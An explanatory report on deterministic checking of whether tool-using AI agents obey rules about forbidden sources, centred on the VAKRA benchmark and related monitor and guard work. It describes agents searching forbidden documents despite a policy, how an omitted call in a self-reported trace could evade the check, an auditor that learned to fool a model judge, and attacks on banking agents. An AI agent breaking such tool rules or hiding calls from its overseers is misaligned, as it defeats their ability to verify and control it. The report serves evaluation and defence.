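# Deterministic Checks of Whether AI Agents Obey Rules on Tools and Sources

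## What it means to check an agent's sources

In this report, an AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools and reading what they return. Some benchmarks give the agent a question, a set of tools and a rule restricting where it may look, such as "do not use documents for this question". After the run, a program checks the record of the agent's calls to determine whether it kept the rule. The check is deterministic if the program always gives the same verdict for the same record and rule, without using a language model to reach it. The verdict does not depend on whether the agent answered the question correctly.

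An agent might have some tools that query a film database through APIs, interfaces that accept a structured request and return a structured record, and others that search text documents. A user asks where the director of *Jaws* was born, and the instructions include the rule "Do not use documents to answer questions related to movies". The agent looks up the film, finds that Steven Spielberg directed it, then searches the documents for his birthplace despite the rule and correctly answers "Cincinnati". The *Jaws* question is made up, but the rule comes from a sample task in *VAKRA* (Naik, Murthi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that combine APIs with document search. *VAKRA* marks a run that breaks such a rule as a failure even when the answer is correct.

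Each request that the agent makes to a tool is a tool call. It has a name and arguments, for instance `search_documents` with the query "Steven Spielberg birthplace". A source is anything that a call can draw information from, so the *Jaws* agent has two, the film database and the document collection, however many tools read from each. The model cannot open either one by itself, since all it produces is text. A piece of software called the harness picks the request out of that text, runs the tool, hands the result back to the model and writes everything down. (Usage varies: Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, keep the word "harness" for a layer that can also block calls.)

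The harness records each run as a trace, an ordered list of messages, tool calls and tool results. Elkoussy and Perez store each step as a tuple $(n_i, a_i, r_i, i)$, which contains the tool's name, the arguments, the result and the step's position in the run. Checks do not read the model's internal reasoning. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) states that its monitors neither observe nor constrain that reasoning.

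### A definition of adherence

Let $q$ be a question and $F(q)$ the set of sources that the agent must not consult for it. Let the trace contain the calls $c_1, \dots, c_n$, and write $s(c_i)$ for the source of call $c_i$. The run adheres to the rule if and only if

$$s(c_i) \notin F(q) \quad \text{for every } i \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } n.$$

For the *Jaws* question, $F(q)$ has one member, the document collection. The table gives two runs of four calls each, both ending in the answer "Cincinnati".

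| Call | Run A | Source | Run B | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `find_film("Jaws")` | film database | `find_film("Jaws")` | film database |
| 2 | `get_director("Jaws")` | film database | `get_director("Jaws")` | film database |
| 3 | `get_person("Spielberg")`, no match | film database | `search_documents("Steven Spielberg birthplace")` | documents |
| 4 | `get_person("Steven Spielberg")` | film database | `get_person("Steven Spielberg")` | film database |

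On run A, the program makes four comparisons, finds no forbidden source and returns a pass. On run B, the third comparison finds a match because the document collection is in $F(q)$, so the program returns a violation at call 3. It doesn't need to check call 4.

The formula doesn't include the answer, so two runs with the same answer can get opposite verdicts. Elkoussy and Perez illustrate this with an agent that answers questions about code. In one trace, the agent searches the repository and reads a file before answering. In the other, it gives the same answer without retrieving anything, so a grader that looks only at answers can't distinguish the two.

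One drawback is that a run with no calls always adheres, because with $n = 0$ there is nothing to compare. So an agent that makes no calls passes even if it refuses the question or answers it from what the model memorised in training. Adherence is therefore a narrow notion that covers only where the agent looked.

### Determinism, and what a model judge does instead

The program in the example computes its verdict from the trace and the rule alone, so the same trace and rule give the same verdict whenever and wherever someone runs it. A checker should have this property, and *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tests it for a deterministic verifier of agent actions. Across 1,134 traces with 2,975 tool calls, the verifier made the same decision on every call whether it read the finished trace or went through it one call at a time, as it would during a live run. The live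 runs were simulated from recordings, so this is more a test of the code than a discovery about agents.

Kekatos and colleagues offer a stronger demonstration because they compared separately written programs. They stated their rules in a formal logic, then used their own reference monitor and three existing monitoring tools to check 483 recorded attacks on agents against those rules. All four programs flagged the same 347 attacks.

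The usual alternative is a model judge, a language model that is given the answer or the trace with grading instructions and returns a grade. Its verdicts can change even when the input and model version stay the same and the temperature, the parameter that controls random sampling, is set to zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times under these conditions on the same comparisons of chatbot answers and found that between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports flip rates of 2.8% and 7.9% at temperature zero for two smaller OpenAI models. Neither paper isolates the cause, but both suggest it may be how cloud services batch and round their arithmetic.

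These studies concern judges of chat answers, not of agent traces. For Ayyagari's main judge, the noise largely averaged out, and no candidate's overall result against the baseline reversed between re-runs. But averaging helps less with a check on forbidden sources, because someone who wants to know whether a particular run broke the rule needs the verdict on that run to be reliable.

A judge may also miss the breach. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a judge (Gemini 3 Flash) the full conversation, including every tool call, and the source code of the deterministic grader. Over more than 2,000 traces from five models, the judge missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the grader had found by matching tool-call parameters against its rules. When the server logs were added to its input, the judge missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. The judge therefore did not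 apply the rules reliably even when given both the rules and the evidence. The sample of violations is small, and the comparison favours the grader because its own detections define what counts as a violation. However, Ye and colleagues report that blinded human reviewers supported their conclusion.

Optimising against a model judge can increase its false positives. *PROBE* (2026) describes training an "auditor", a model that tries to provoke policy violations in tool-using agents. For a rule against changing data without confirmation, the violations flagged by a model judge rose from 133 to 302 during training. A deterministic test of the same rule confirmed none of them. The auditor had apparently learned to produce conversations that the judge mistook for violations.

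A deterministic check also needs only one set-membership test per call, with no model fee, and it is open to inspection. Anyone who disputes the verdict on run B can check call 3 against $F(q)$ and say which is wrong.

A check that gives the same result every time can still be wrong. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tests a program with eight hand-written rules on agent runs that contain known faults of six types. The program catches every fault of four types and none of the other two, and re-running it gives the same result. A ninth rule, written afterward, catches all 50 faults of one missed type with no false alarms on clean runs, but it also flags 27 of 47 other agent runs that the original rules pass. *OpenComputer* (2026) examines whether agents completed a task, not which sources they used. In that study, a hard-coded verifier agreed with human reviewers on 113 of 120 tasks, compared with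 95 for a model judge. Re-running the verifier would not remove its seven disagreements with the reviewers.

Determinism doesn't make the trace complete either. Several of the rules that Kekatos and colleagues wrote require approval before a risky action. The recorded runs of AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, contain no approval events, so these rules fire whenever an agent takes a risky type of action. They fired on 36 of 123 harmless runs. The monitor evaluated the formula correctly each time, but the traces didn't record whether anyone had approved the action.

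### Why "never consult X" suits a program

Some rules are easier to check than others, and a distinction from computer science explains why. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) describes two kinds of requirement on the execution of a program. A safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happens, and a liveness property requires that some "good thing" eventually does. "Safety" here is a technical term, unrelated to how much harm the bad thing causes.

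Their formal definition of safety captures the idea that the bad thing is beyond repair. Let $\sigma$ be an execution, $\sigma_i$ its first $i$ steps, and $\beta$ any continuation. $P$ is a safety property if and only if, for every $\sigma$,

$$\sigma \not\models P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \not\models P.$$

In words, if an execution violates $P$, then there is a point in it after which no continuation whatever could restore $P$. (Alpern and Schneider state this for infinite executions, and treat a run that has ended as one that repeats its last state forever.)

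The forbidden-source rule meets the definition. If a run breaks the rule, there is a first call $c_k$ whose source is in $F(q)$. That call stays in the trace whatever the agent does next, so every continuation also breaks the rule. In run B, $k$ is 3, so the run still breaks the rule even though the agent returns to the film database at call 4.

A finite piece of a trace is thus enough to prove a breach. If the harness had crashed after call 3 of run B, the three recorded calls would still prove that the agent broke the rule. By contrast, the first three calls of run A contain nothing forbidden but establish nothing about the fourth, so a pass is only as reliable as the assurance that the trace contains every call.

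An unfinished run cannot break the rule "the agent must consult the film database at some point", because the next call might be to the database. Elkoussy and Perez's system can block calls before they execute, but it therefore defers "eventually" constraints until the run is over. A program can check both bans and requirements of this kind on a finished trace, so the distinction between them matters most to someone who wants to stop the agent in time. Many ordinary instructions combine the two. "Use the film database and nothing else" contains a ban on other sources, which is a safety property, and a requirement to use the database, which is not. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property can be split in this way.

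Fifteen years later, Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a mechanism that just watches a program run and stops it before a violation can enforce only safety properties, and not quite all of them. One of his examples of a safety property is access control, which restricts which operations a user or program may perform on which objects. A forbidden-source rule is access control applied to an agent instead of a user. Recent work on agents builds directly on his result. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) uses it as background for a theory of runtime checks on tool-using agents, and *VIGIL* (2026) observes that on a finite recorded trace a safety property expands into a formula without quantifiers. For run A, that formula is four statements of the form "$s(c_i)$ is not in $F(q)$", joined by "and".

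Schneider also acknowledged that the theory leaves some work to the engineer. One of his examples is a policy that forbids sending messages after reading a file. The formal version matches the intended policy only if its predicate for "send" covers every way of sending a message, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target". The function $s$ in the definition of adherence must be complete in the same way. If some tool reaches the document collection under another name and $s$ does not reflect this, the formula will pass a run it should fail.

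### Requested, shown, used

"The agent used a forbidden source" can mean that the agent requested the source, that the source's content reached the agent, or that the content affected the answer. In run B the agent requested the documents, and if the search returned a passage, it also saw their content. If the harness refused the search at call 3, the agent made the request but saw nothing from the documents. An agent could also see forbidden content without requesting it, if a record in the film database contained a paragraph copied from one of the documents. The formula above would pass such a run because it tests only requests.

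It is harder to check whether a source influenced the answer. Schneider classifies restrictions on information flow as policies that are not properties of single executions, because whether information flows from one variable to another in a given run depends partly on the values the second variable takes in other possible runs. In the example, one would have to know what the agent would have answered if the search had returned a different passage or none, which requires running the agent again under altered conditions. The trace of run B is not enough to determine whether the agent got "Cincinnati" from the result of call 3, from the result of call 4, or from what it knew before making any call.

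## How the VAKRA benchmark checks for forbidden sources

Researchers at IBM built *VAKRA* to resemble work inside a company, where some facts are in databases and others in documents. Three of its four groups of tasks involve only APIs and have no policies. The fourth adds document search and conversations of several turns, and 244 of its test questions come with a written policy on which sources the agent may use, like the movie rule in the *Jaws* example.

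### Keeping the two kinds of source apart

The APIs come from BIRD-SQL, a public set of databases with questions that a database query can answer. Naik and colleagues turned these into more than 8,000 functions across 62 subject domains, such as hockey, restaurants and Disney films. A domain has 116 functions on average and 328 at most. Each domain also has 20,000 texts for document search, drawn from two public datasets of Wikipedia passages. The agent searches them with a tool that takes a query and returns the closest matches.

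A question can take several steps, called hops, and each hop draws on one kind of source. In an "API–document" question, for instance, the agent first gets a name from an API and then looks that name up in the documents.

If the same fact were available from both kinds of source, banning one of them would have no predictable effect. Naik and colleagues therefore use a language model to remove documents that could answer questions meant for the APIs, and to discard document questions that the APIs could answer. For the second check, the model is given a description of the database's columns and the conversation so far, and is asked whether a query could produce the answer. If it answers yes, it must also write the query, and the pipeline drops the whole conversation. A further pass removes documents that could answer questions from unrelated domains. According to IBM's *Inside VAKRA* (2026),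 this filtering is intended to make the information for each hop available in only one source.

This separation makes it possible to work out in advance what a policy does to a question. Write $N(q)$ for the set of source types that the hops of question $q$ need and, as before, $F(q)$ for the set of forbidden ones. If every hop has exactly one possible source, then

$$\text{the policy changes the correct answer} \iff N(q) \cap F(q) \neq \varnothing.$$

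The formula isn't in the paper, but it matches how Naik and colleagues sort their policy questions by whether the policy changes the answer.

The *Jaws* question would not pass the filter in its original form, because Spielberg's birthplace was in both the film database and the documents, and *VAKRA* would require it to be in only one. The agent could not find the birthplace without breaking the movie rule if it were only in the documents, and obeying the rule would not make the question any harder if it were only in the database.

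The filter relies on a language model's judgement, however, so the deterministic check depends on data that a model helped to sort. Suppose the policy forbids APIs, but the filter misses a document that answers a question meant for them. An agent that finds this document obeys the rule and answers correctly, yet the run fails because the expected response is that no tool can help. The policy check would still return the right verdict, but the answer key would be wrong. The filter may also discard a document question unnecessarily, because the model is given the meanings of the database's columns but not the contents of its rows. A suitable column may exist even though the database lacks the particular fact. This error is less harmful because it only makes the benchmark smaller.

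It is unclear how often facts remain available from both kinds of source. Three annotators rated 60 of the questions from the fourth group, and 96% met the quality threshold. The criteria included whether the question was consistent and whether it gave away its own answer, but none covered whether the question could also be answered from the other kind of source.

### From the written rule to the verdict

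The policies are in plain English. One of IBM's samples applies to queries about "Technology & Software", briefly describes that topic, and allows the agent to use only document retrievers. The agent has to work out whether the question falls under the topic, and then which of its tools count as document retrievers. The baseline agent gets the policy as an extra line in its prompt, labelled as a constraint on tool usage, and gets no other help in following it.

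Each question comes with its own policy specification, so the checking program doesn't need to decide whether a question is about software. Naik and colleagues group their domains into twelve clusters, one of which is also called "Technology & Software" and another "Movies/TV & Social Media". The benchmark's builders probably decided whether a question met the topic condition by looking up its domain's cluster.

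Each call in the trace has a tag for its source type, either API or document collection. The tags are easy to assign because the pipeline that generated the questions and tools already has this information. Even a domain with more than a hundred tools needs only a lookup from each tool to one of the two labels. In the notation used earlier, $s(c_i)$ can take only two values, and the program fails the run if $s(c_i)$ is in $F(q)$ for any call $c_i$.

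In the paper's movie example, the question requires a document search followed by an API call, and the policy is the movie rule. $N(q)$ therefore contains both source types, while $F(q)$ contains documents. Without the policy, the agent would search the documents, pass what it found to the API and report the result. The policy forbids the document search, so the expected answer changes to "No relevant tool call to answer the given query."

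If the agent searches the documents anyway, the program sees a call with the wrong tag and records a violation. The agent passes the policy check if it leaves the documents alone, but it succeeds on the question only if it also says that it can't answer.

The software policy is the reverse, with $F(q)$ containing the APIs. If the answer to a software question is in the documents, the policy doesn't change what the agent should say, but the agent can still break the policy. For example, a run fails if the agent tries an API first, gets nothing useful, and then finds the right answer in the documents.

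As the paper's appendix describes the check, the tag applies to a call regardless of what the call returns, so a document search that finds nothing counts as much as one that finds the answer.

Two tags are enough to check a ban on all documents or on all APIs. A policy that allowed one API and forbade another would need more specific tags than the appendix describes. Naik and colleagues write that policies specify which "tools or retrieval collections" are permissible, but the published samples only distinguish documents from everything else.

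An agent may also pass mainly because of the software around the model. IBM lets agent builders enforce the policies however they like. A builder could have a program read the policy and remove the document tools before the model starts, so the agent couldn't break the rule. A document tool can also be removed by accident. OpenAI's interface accepts at most 128 tools, fewer than some domains have, so the baseline offers a shortlisting step that keeps only the tools whose names and descriptions best match the question. If this step drops the document search tool, the agent can't use it and automatically complies with a ban on documents.

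### Where the policy check sits in the scoring

Two other tests determine whether a run succeeds. In one, the evaluator executes the agent's calls again on the live tools and checks whether the responses contain everything in the responses of a reference solution. The agent may therefore make different calls from the reference solution, as long as it retrieves the same information. When this comparison is inconclusive, perhaps because the same data comes back in another format, a model judge decides.

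In the other test, a model judge assesses whether the final answer agrees with the reference answer and whether the tool responses support it. The judge in both tests is GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, run at temperature zero. In the project's repository, Naik and colleagues advertise "deterministic evaluation with live tool replay". That describes the policy check and the tools accurately, but a judge at temperature zero can still give different verdicts on the same answer, as Ayyagari found for judges of chat answers.

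The comparison of tool results checks only for missing information, so an agent can make any number of extra calls without failing it. Of the tests, only the policy check penalises an agent simply for making a call.

When a policy makes a question unanswerable, the reference solution may contain no tool calls, as the movie example suggests. If so, the agent has no results to recover and automatically passes the comparison of tool results. Its score then depends almost entirely on how the judge treats a statement that the question can't be answered. Under the instructions for judging support, such a statement counts as grounded if and only if the required information is missing from the material. An agent that kept away from the documents should meet this condition, since the permitted tools don't have the information.

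The published descriptions disagree about the order of the tests. In the paper, Naik and colleagues describe a "waterfall" in which a run must pass each stage to reach the next. They put tool results first, the final answer second and the policy check third, and say that the policy check is independent of answer correctness. These claims seem to conflict, because if only runs with accepted answers reach the third stage, the policy check never runs on a wrong answer.

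*Inside VAKRA*, published by IBM in April 2026, describes the policy check as running first, and Naik and colleagues also list it first on the leaderboard page. That page gives the judge a different role, however, comparing final answers only when the tool responses do not match exactly. The rule that a correct answer with a violation counts as a failure is compatible with either order. Running the check first seems more likely because only that order fits the claim of independence, but confirming this would require reading the evaluator's code.

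The order of the tests doesn't affect the final score, since a run has to pass all of them, but it does matter for counting violations. Suppose Spielberg's birthplace is only in the documents and the movie rule applies. The table shows the failure reason the evaluator would record for each of three runs.

| What the agent does | Policy check first | Policy check third |
|---|---|---|
| Searches the documents, answers "Cincinnati" | Violation | Wrong answer |
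| Uses only the film database, answers "Cincinnati" from memory | Wrong answer | Wrong answer |
| Uses only the film database, reports that no permitted tool can answer | Success | Success |

The evaluator finds one violation in these three runs if it checks the policy first, but none if it checks the policy third, because by then the run that searched the documents has already failed for not giving the expected answer. Checking the policy third would miss most violations on the questions where the policy matters most.

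Policies also carry little weight in the overall ranking. Each of the four task groups contributes a quarter of the leaderboard score. Within the fourth group, questions that need both APIs and documents count double. If an agent gets $m$ of $M$ such questions right, and $k$ of the $K$ questions that need only one kind of source, its score for the group is

$$\frac{2m + k}{2M + K}.$$

Policy questions make up a little over a third of the group. Before the double weighting, they determine about 9% of the leaderboard score, so an agent could fail all of them without falling far in the ranking.

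### What the run record contains

A pass is weak evidence of compliance if calls are missing from the trace. The trace should be complete for the runs that Naik and colleagues carried out themselves. The agent has no direct access to the databases or document indices, and it reaches its tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside software. According to IBM's *Introducing VAKRA*, agents can interact only through these tools, so they have no browser or command line with which to open a document without making a recorded call.

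Every model runs inside the same simple ReAct agent, in which the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. The harness writes the trace in JSON, a structured text format. Some models can't issue tool calls through a dedicated interface and write them as ordinary text, so the harness can also extract calls from text. If a run exceeds its time limit, the harness records an error and moves on to the next question.

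Before the first question, the harness checks that the tools are the expected ones. Naik and colleagues store a checksum for each domain, computed from the names and input formats of its tools. The tool server and the benchmark runner both recompute it, and a mismatch stops the run. This also helps the policy check, because a source tag is only correct if the tool under a given name is the one the benchmark's builders intended. But the checksum doesn't cover a tool's code or the data behind it, so it wouldn't change if a search tool kept its name and input format but started reading from a different collection.

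For entries on the public leaderboard, participants run their own agents and send in files. The file format that Naik and colleagues specify has one record per question, with the answer and a list of calls. A call on the list looks like this:

`{"name": "get_hockey_teams", "arguments": {"season": 2018}}`

The record doesn't include what the tool returned, so the evaluator replays the calls to get the results. A replayed call should return what the original call did, because the databases, the documents and the model that powers the search all come with the benchmark.

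Replay can't reveal a call that isn't on the list, though. In the sample code for participants, the agent calls a tool in one step and adds the call to the list in another, so the list is the participant's own account of the run. The program checks only the listed calls for forbidden sources. A pass therefore shows that the agent obeyed the rule only if the list includes every forbidden call it made. A log kept by the tool server would be better evidence.

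If the file leaves out a call that the agent needed to find the answer, the replayed responses will lack that information, and the run should fail the comparison of tool results or the test of whether those results support the answer. But a missing call can go undetected when the policy has no effect on the answer, because the permitted sources then suffice by construction. Suppose an agent is barred from the documents, searches them anyway, finds nothing useful, and then gets the right answer from the database. If the search is missing from its file, the run passes every test. A bug in the participant's logging code could cause this as easily as cheating could.

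There is no evidence that any participant has submitted such a file. Naik and colleagues review submissions before adding them to the leaderboard, and they recommend that participants include the code or run details needed to reproduce the results. Rerunning the agent could reveal a missing call. Participants must also run a validation script before submitting, but it is meant to catch malformed files, and a file with one call removed is still well formed.

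The scorer also evaluates only the last turn of each conversation, which the agent answers with the earlier turns as context. In one example from the repository, the first turn uses an API, the second uses documents, and the third uses both. If a policy banned documents in the third turn, the agent might still use a fact from the documents that appears in the earlier turns. The policy check would have nothing to flag because the agent made no call to get that fact.

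### Results by policy category

Naik and colleagues tested eleven models on the fourth group of tasks. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model passed all the tests, including the policy check if the question had a policy.

| Model | Policy changes the answer | Policy has no effect | No policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.9 | 40.7 | 31.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.4 | 31.5 | 21.5 |
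| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.4 | 25.9 | 21.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.7 | 27.2 | 21.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 7.3 | 24.7 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.9 | 25.9 | 17.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.1 | 24.7 | 16.8 |
| LLaMA-405B | 3.7 | 17.9 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3.7 | 16.7 | 14.5 |
| Granite-4h-small | 3.7 | 21.6 | 15.8 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 4.9 | 18.5 | 16.3 |

Every model scores lower when the policy changes the answer than when it has no effect, and the drop is steep for ten of the eleven. GPT-5.5, the best model overall, falls from 40.7% to 4.9%. The exception is GPT-OSS-120B, which falls from 24.7% to 17.1%, still slightly above its score on questions without a policy. In April, IBM reported a clear drop for every model except Granite, but in the later table Granite falls from 21.6% to 3.7%.

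The paper doesn't give the number of questions in each of the two policy categories, but the percentages suggest 82 in "changes the answer" and 162 in "no effect". Every percentage in each column corresponds to a whole number of successes out of that total, and the two totals add up to 244, the stated number of policy questions. This split is inferred from rounded figures and would need to be confirmed by counting the questions in the dataset.

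If it is right, a score of 2.4% means 2 successes out of 82, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 8.5% (by Wilson's method, which suits small proportions). A score of 3.7% would mean 3 successes, with an interval of 1.3% to 10.2%. Most of the differences in this column are therefore too small to rank the models. The exception is GPT-OSS-120B, which succeeded on 14 questions and has an interval of 10.5% to 26.6%, above both of the others.

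The paper gives two totals for the fourth group. The text lists 664 questions, 244 with a policy and 420 without. The table of dataset statistics and the repository list 644, which would leave 400 without a policy. The results in the "no policy" column fit neither 420 nor 400. No whole number of successes out of 420 gives Gemini's 21.8%, and none out of 400 gives GPT-5.5's 31.9%. All eleven figures in the column fit a total of 386, so the reported results may exclude some questions, though the paper doesn't mention excluding any.

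Naik and colleagues single out Claude Opus 4.7 for its score of 2.4%, compared with 3.7% for "the next-lowest models". They suggest that it fails to recognise when a policy makes a question unanswerable, and answers it anyway. However, Gemini 3 Flash also scored 2.4%, and the gap between 2.4% and 3.7% is one question. The explanation may still be correct, but the score can't establish it, because several different kinds of run end in the same failure.

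In some of these runs, the agent breaks the policy by searching the forbidden source, whether it then reports what it finds or declines to answer. In others, the agent follows the policy but still fails. It may answer with something vaguely relevant from a permitted source, or answer from the model's memory alone. It may correctly decline, but in words that the judge doesn't accept. The run may also end in an error or a timeout before the agent answers.

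The paper doesn't report violation rates, and its success rates only limit what they could be. A successful run can't contain a violation, so the share of runs with a violation is at most 100% minus the success rate. For Claude Opus 4.7, that share could be anywhere from 0% to 97.6% on questions where the policy changes the answer. For GPT-5.5, it could be anywhere from 0% to 59.3% on questions where the policy has no effect. Benchmarks that report adherence separately from task success avoid this problem.

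A few details suggest that violations don't explain all the failures. LLaMA-405B averaged 0.98 tool calls per question in this group, so at least a few of its runs contained no calls and couldn't have broken any ban. GPT-5.5 averaged 5.76 calls, which gave it many more opportunities to use a forbidden source. Yet where the policy changes the answer, the two models had similar success rates, 3.7% for LLaMA-405B and 4.9% for GPT-5.5. This is weak evidence, because a single call is enough for a violation. IBM also reports that models sometimes understood the policy but couldn't answer the question correctly, though it doesn't say how often this happened.

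GPT-OSS-120B's relatively high score is equally hard to interpret. The model may be better at detecting when a policy rules out the source it needs, or it may just be more likely to decline. An agent that declined every question without making a call could succeed on most or all of the 82 questions, if the judge accepted its wording, but would fail the other 162. GPT-OSS-120B was also the judge, so it graded its own answers. Naik and colleagues don't report results with a different judge, which would have shown whether grading itself raised its score.

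All eleven models did better on questions with a policy that has no effect on the answer than on questions with no policy. For GPT-5.5, the difference is almost nine percentage points. The policy may act as a hint, since an instruction to use only document retrievers points to the right source when the answer is in the documents. The questions without a policy may also just be harder, as the categories contain different questions. Running the same questions with and without their policies would help separate these explanations. It would also show how many of the 82 questions each model could answer without the policy that forbids the source it needs.

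## Turning a written policy into code

The checking program in *VAKRA* is given its rules ready-made, but a company usually starts with a written policy. Someone has to translate each sentence of the policy into a test on tool names, arguments, results and stored data, and they can get it wrong in several ways.

### What the rule writer has to decide

A rule can list either the sources the agent must not use or the only ones it may use. The two lists give the same verdicts until someone adds a source. Suppose the film agent later gets a web search tool and uses it to find Spielberg's birthplace. A ban on documents passes this run, while a rule that permits only the film database fails it. As the set of tools grows, a list of bans therefore tends to miss violations, and a list of permissions tends to raise false alarms.

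Policy code also has to handle missing information. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes software that turns written policies into checks on tool calls. Its rules are either prohibitions, which block a call while some condition holds, or preconditions, which block a call until some condition holds. If the fact that decides the condition is missing, a prohibition lets the call through and a precondition blocks it. The software therefore gives preconditions priority when it translates clauses about approval.

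The writer also has to decide whether the rule applies to a tool, a collection, a document, a field in a record or an argument of a call. Suppose the film agent has one document tool, `search(collection, query)`, which searches both published reviews and private studio memos, and the policy allows the reviews but forbids the memos.

| Call | Correct verdict | Rule bans the tool | Rule allows the tool | Rule bans the argument "memos" |
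|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search("reviews", "Jaws")` | Pass | Violation | Pass | Pass |
| `search("memos", "Jaws")` | Violation | Violation | Pass | Violation |

A rule that checks only the tool's name gives both calls the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them. Here the program can tell the calls apart by the argument that names the collection. If the tool took only a query and searched both collections together, the program would need a label on every returned document, and it could check those labels only after the search had run.

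Yu and colleagues ran into this problem on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers under a written company policy. The airline policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets the customer upgrade the cabin on the same flights. The tool `update_reservation_flights` makes both kinds of change, and the *NOMOS* rule blocked it for every basic economy booking. In a sample of refused calls, this rule was responsible for 15, all of them attempts to change only the cabin. At least four were legitimate, and the others may have broken different clauses.

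A rule that allows or blocks whole records can also be too coarse. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), who work at Redpanda, a company that runs such a system in production, tested software that sits between an agent and its tools and can refuse calls, drop records and remove fields. With controls on calls and whole records only, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no security failure, such as protected data reaching the model, in 46.7% of trials. Removing forbidden fields from permitted records raised this to 69.4%. Masking values and restricting writes as well raised it to 100% on this set of tasks, but the share of trials in which the agent did the requested job fell from 75.1% to 66.2%.

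A rule writer can settle a condition such as "for questions about movies" before the run, which fixes $F(q)$. Other conditions depend on what happens during the run. For instance, the airline policy allows a cancellation within 24 hours of booking, but the agent learns the booking time only when it looks up the reservation. The set of forbidden calls then depends on the earlier steps of the trace as well as on the question.

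Deriving the rules from the user's request can leave gaps. Progent has a language model write and update access rules for each task. When Yu and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks succeeded in 16 of 288 cases, nine of them in a single task where the user asks the agent to pay a bill like last month's. The request names no account, so rules based on it couldn't restrict who received the money. A fixed rule in *NOMOS* allowed payments only to accounts the user had named or paid before. It stopped these attacks but also refused a legitimate payment in another task, where the account number appeared only in the bill.

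### Verifiers written by hand

*PROBE*, which trained an auditor to provoke violations, used a simulated flight-booking service with eight tools and 20 policies. For each policy, the researchers wrote a verifier, a function that takes the whole trace and the database state and returns 1 if the agent broke the policy and 0 otherwise. In one run, a customer asked for a flight without saying where from. The agent asked for the missing city, but it also called `search_flights` without the required origin. The verifier for correct tool use caught the call, which the customer could not have seen.

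Each policy also has a severity weight $\sigma_i$ of 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. If $v_i$ is 1 when the agent broke policy $i$ at least once during the run, the severity of the run is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{20} \sigma_i v_i.$$

Each policy counts once, however often the agent breaks it. Without that limit, policies that apply to almost every reply, such as mentioning premium options, would far outweigh those that apply only to a booking.

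A verifier can also return 0 because the agent never did anything the policy covers. In one run, the customer repeatedly asked for seats for eight people, but the agent never called the booking tool, so the verifier for the passenger limit had no booking to check. More than 90% of the agent's tool calls were searches, which left several of the most severe policies untested.

Sixteen of the verifiers were code from the start. The other four, including the one for explicit confirmation, initially used a model judge. Two of the researchers labelled 208 cases for these four policies and agreed almost perfectly, but the judge matched their labels in only 39.6% of cases. *PROBE* then replaced the judge with code for the final scoring. The best auditors' coverage fell from 60% of the policies to 55%, because the code confirmed no violation of the confirmation policy. The new code may miss violations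 that depend on the meaning of a reply.

*SOPBench*, a benchmark by Li and colleagues (2025), applies the same idea to operating procedures and encodes them as constraints.

Yu and colleagues measured how accurate hand-written rules are, which is rarely done. They wrote 16 rules for the airline policy and 11 for a retail policy as an independent measure of violations. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge 160 calls that changed data, and checked the disagreements against the transcripts. When the model was given only the clauses that the rules covered, its verdicts differed from the rules' results on 77 calls. The model had the facts wrong in 30 of these cases, and the rules had missed a violation in three, including a refund to a card that the customer hadn't paid with. Two of the retail rules were added as a result of this audit, and they raised the measured violation rate of the unprotected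 retail agent from 27.7% to 30.8%.

Another 43 disagreements were matters of interpretation, and one remained unresolved. The policy requires the customer's confirmation before a change. If the agent announces three changes and the customer says "yes", the rules count that as approval for one change, while the judge counted it as approval for all three. Under the judge's reading, the violation rate of the unprotected airline agent falls from 66.3% to 36.8%. The code is deterministic under either reading, so the policy's owner has to choose between them.

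The audit also couldn't reveal mistakes that the judge and the rules shared. The hand-written rules and the generated rule both treat cabin upgrades on basic economy bookings as violations, so comparing the two sets of rules didn't reveal the problem.

### Guard code generated from a policy document

Writing such rules takes an engineer's time, but a language model can do much of the work in advance. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolGuard, a system developed at IBM. ToolGuard takes a policy document, a description of the tools and the structure of the company's data, and produces guards, which are functions that each run just before a particular tool.

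A language model first splits the document into separate requirements and assigns them to tools. For example, one passage in the airline policy contains three requirements for `cancel_reservation`, covering cancellation within 24 hours, the role of travel insurance and the customer's confirmation. The model also writes examples of requests that comply with each requirement and requests that violate it. In a second stage, the pipeline turns these examples into tests and has a model write the guard. It then checks the code, runs the tests and feeds any errors back to the model, repeating until the tests pass or it reaches a limit on attempts.

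The tests and the guard come from the same reading of the policy, so a misread clause could produce a wrong guard and a wrong test that it passes. Zwerdling and colleagues therefore checked both stages against their own answers. In the first stage, GPT-4o found 77% of the policy passages that were relevant to a tool, and 88% of the passages it chose were correct. Its accuracy fell when they added irrelevant policies to the document. For the second stage, they wrote 61 tests covering the six tools that change data. Guards written by GPT-4.1 passed an average of 82% of these tests when a person matched the requirements to the tools, and 75% when GPT-4o did the matching.

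The guards failed more often on tests with permitted calls than on tests with forbidden ones. According to Zwerdling and colleagues, the model had often invented code that didn't work, so the guard crashed before it could approve the call. In the first stage, overlooking a requirement is a more serious error than including an irrelevant passage, because a reviewer can easily delete the passage but has to reread the whole document to find a missing requirement.

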